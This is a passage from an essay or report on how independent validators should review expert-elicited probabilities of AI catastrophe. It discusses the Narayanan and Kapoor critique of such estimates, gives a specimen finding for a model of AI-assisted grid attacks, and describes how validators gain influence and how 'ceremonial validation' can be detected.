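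The figure is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and nearly all of those questions are about events with probabilities above 1%. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and the events' true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about 1,400 independent questions would be enough. That is far fewer, but nobody has 1,400 independent questions that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the conclusion still holds.

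Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI could transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and the logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster far more for dismissing an event that happens than for exaggerating one that doesn't. They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, since they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build a track record. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

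Defenders of forecasting reply that officials who refuse to use numbers still rely on judgments about the risk, and that those judgments are harder to see. One person may use "negligible" for 1 in 100 and another for 1 in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which compares probabilities without giving numbers. Halstead and Righetti defend their worm estimates similarly, arguing that intuitions are biased too and that numbers make it clearer why people disagree. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay added that, because the risk is uncertain, a policy that has to do some good if the risk is negligible should also have to do some good if it is high.

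Writing the number down doesn't guarantee people will understand it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

The critics are right that no check on the elicitation, the coherence of the answers or the experts' scores can establish that the chance of extinction is 0.01% rather than 1%. A validator should therefore refuse to approve an extinction estimate as proof that a risk is above or below a numerical limit. This objection is weaker for models of smaller catastrophes. There have been two major computer worms since 2009, which is too few to estimate a rate precisely but enough to cast doubt on an estimate of one a month. Experimenters can also measure some of the steps in these models.

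The defenders are right that verbal estimates can hide judgments that numbers expose, and validators see this in practice. A validator can ask an expert who says 1 in 400 why it isn't 1 in 4,000, and may find that the expert misread the question. If the expert says only "negligible", the validator has little to test. This is a reason to state numbers and examine them, but not to let them decide policy.

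The two sides are closer than they seem on what governments should do. In the table of safeguards, checking users saves $250 million a year by one team's estimate and $20 million by the other's. The checks cost $15 million, so they are worth buying whichever team is right. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of policy, and identifying it requires a range of estimates.

### A specimen finding

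Suppose the modellers of grid attacks want to show that the expected loss is below the regulator's limit. A validator's finding might look like this:

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Parameter | Chance that a serious attempt using the AI system blacks out a region, which the modellers put at 1 in 4,000 |
| Defect | The modellers gave one of the two experts all the weight because of scores on ten seed questions, none of them about rare successes |
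| Effect on the result | With equal weights, the expected loss rises from $50 million to $275 million a year, against a limit of $100 million |
| Required change | Report both results, with each expert's answers and reasons. Ask both experts about attacks through suppliers and insiders, which the model omits |
| Permitted use | Comparing safeguards that reduce the chance of success, and arguing for tests of the AI system's hacking ability |
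| Use refused | Showing that the expected loss is below the limit |
| Events that reopen the review | A much more capable AI system, an attack by a route outside the model, more than eight serious attempts in a year, or a result from the planned trial on a mock control network |

The finding doesn't show whether 1 in 4,000 is right. The favoured expert may well be correct, but the modellers haven't adequately justified ignoring the other one.

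Managers are most likely to act on the effect of changing the weights. They can easily ignore a note that the weighting is open to question, but it is harder to ignore a loss of nearly three times the limit under an equally reasonable choice. The effect also explains why the number may be used to compare safeguards that reduce the chance of success by a fixed proportion. A safeguard that halves that chance halves the loss whichever expert is right, so the choice of weights doesn't change the comparison.

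At eight attempts a year, even the lower estimate reaches the limit. The trial is on the list because both experts have written down what they would conclude from each possible result, so the modellers can update the estimates as soon as it ends.

The workshop participants generally agreed that changes in the evidence should trigger updates, and that a fixed timetable alone isn't enough. They wanted modellers to keep a list of the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it. When news arrives, someone can look up which assumptions it affects. A validator should probably also set an expiry date, because an event can trigger an update only if somebody notices it.

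### What gives a validator influence

The US bank guidance SR 26-2 requires that the people who challenge a model be independent and able to get it changed. For an elicited probability, meeting this requirement depends on a few practical conditions.

The validator must be independent of the people who built the model. Under the EU Code, the executive who monitors systemic risk is supposed to have no responsibility for research or product development. That helps, but the executive still works for a company that wants to release its product. Jackson and colleagues' research agenda includes random assignment of auditors, which would stop companies from choosing a lenient one.

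To repeat the pooling and the other checks, the validator also needs each expert's individual answers from before and after discussion, with the reasons for them. The experts can be identified by code names. Halstead and Righetti published the data behind their estimates and the code for their simulations, so outsiders can rerun them. When a model contains details that could help an attacker, workshop participants favoured publishing the general insights and giving the scenarios and parameters only to trusted technical bodies. A validator would need the same access as those bodies. Participants also worried that companies would suppress risk scenarios unless the law protected those who disclosed them in good faith.

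The report has to show decision-makers where people disagree. If eight experts say about 1 in 400 and a ninth says 1 in 60, it should give the ninth expert's figure and reasons next to the pooled estimate. If the validator and the modellers can't agree, each should state their position in the report, because readers learn almost nothing from a compromise such as "some uncertainty remains".

Finally, the validator needs the power to withhold approval for a particular use. Otherwise the modellers can ignore the review. Under the Code, a company may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it relied on the model for that determination and the validator refuses approval, it should have to find another justification before proceeding.

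A validator who gets blamed for disasters but never for delays has an incentive to refuse everything, and companies will then fall back on judgments that nobody has examined. The board or the regulator should therefore be able to overrule the validator, provided that a named person does so in writing, with reasons.

### Ceremonial validation

Narayanan and Kapoor's subtitle refers to speculation that "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". A review can also give speculation unearned credibility, a failure that might be called ceremonial validation. The reviewers hold meetings, write comments and sign a letter, and people then trust the number more, although its value, range and permitted uses haven't changed.

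Past reviews are the first place to check whether a validator has any influence. If ten reviews have produced 40 findings, all about missing references and unclear headings, either all ten models were excellent or the validator has no influence. It is also a warning sign if the company announces a release date before the validator receives the file, if the same serious finding comes back every year and is marked "accepted" each time, or if nobody involved can describe a result that would have led to a refusal.

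The wording of the verdict also tends to change as people repeat it. For example, a validator might write that the model is suitable for comparing safeguards. The board's summary might then say only that the model is suitable, and the press release might say that independent experts have validated the company's risk estimate. To prevent this, the validator can require, as a condition of the review, that anyone who cites it also quote the permitted and refused uses.

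None of these signs is conclusive, because a sound model may need few changes. A regulator who suspects that the validation is a formality can test it by submitting a model with a serious planted error, such as a success rate ten times too low. The validator isn't competent enough if it misses the error, and it lacks the authority to do the job if it reports the error but the company uses the number anyway.
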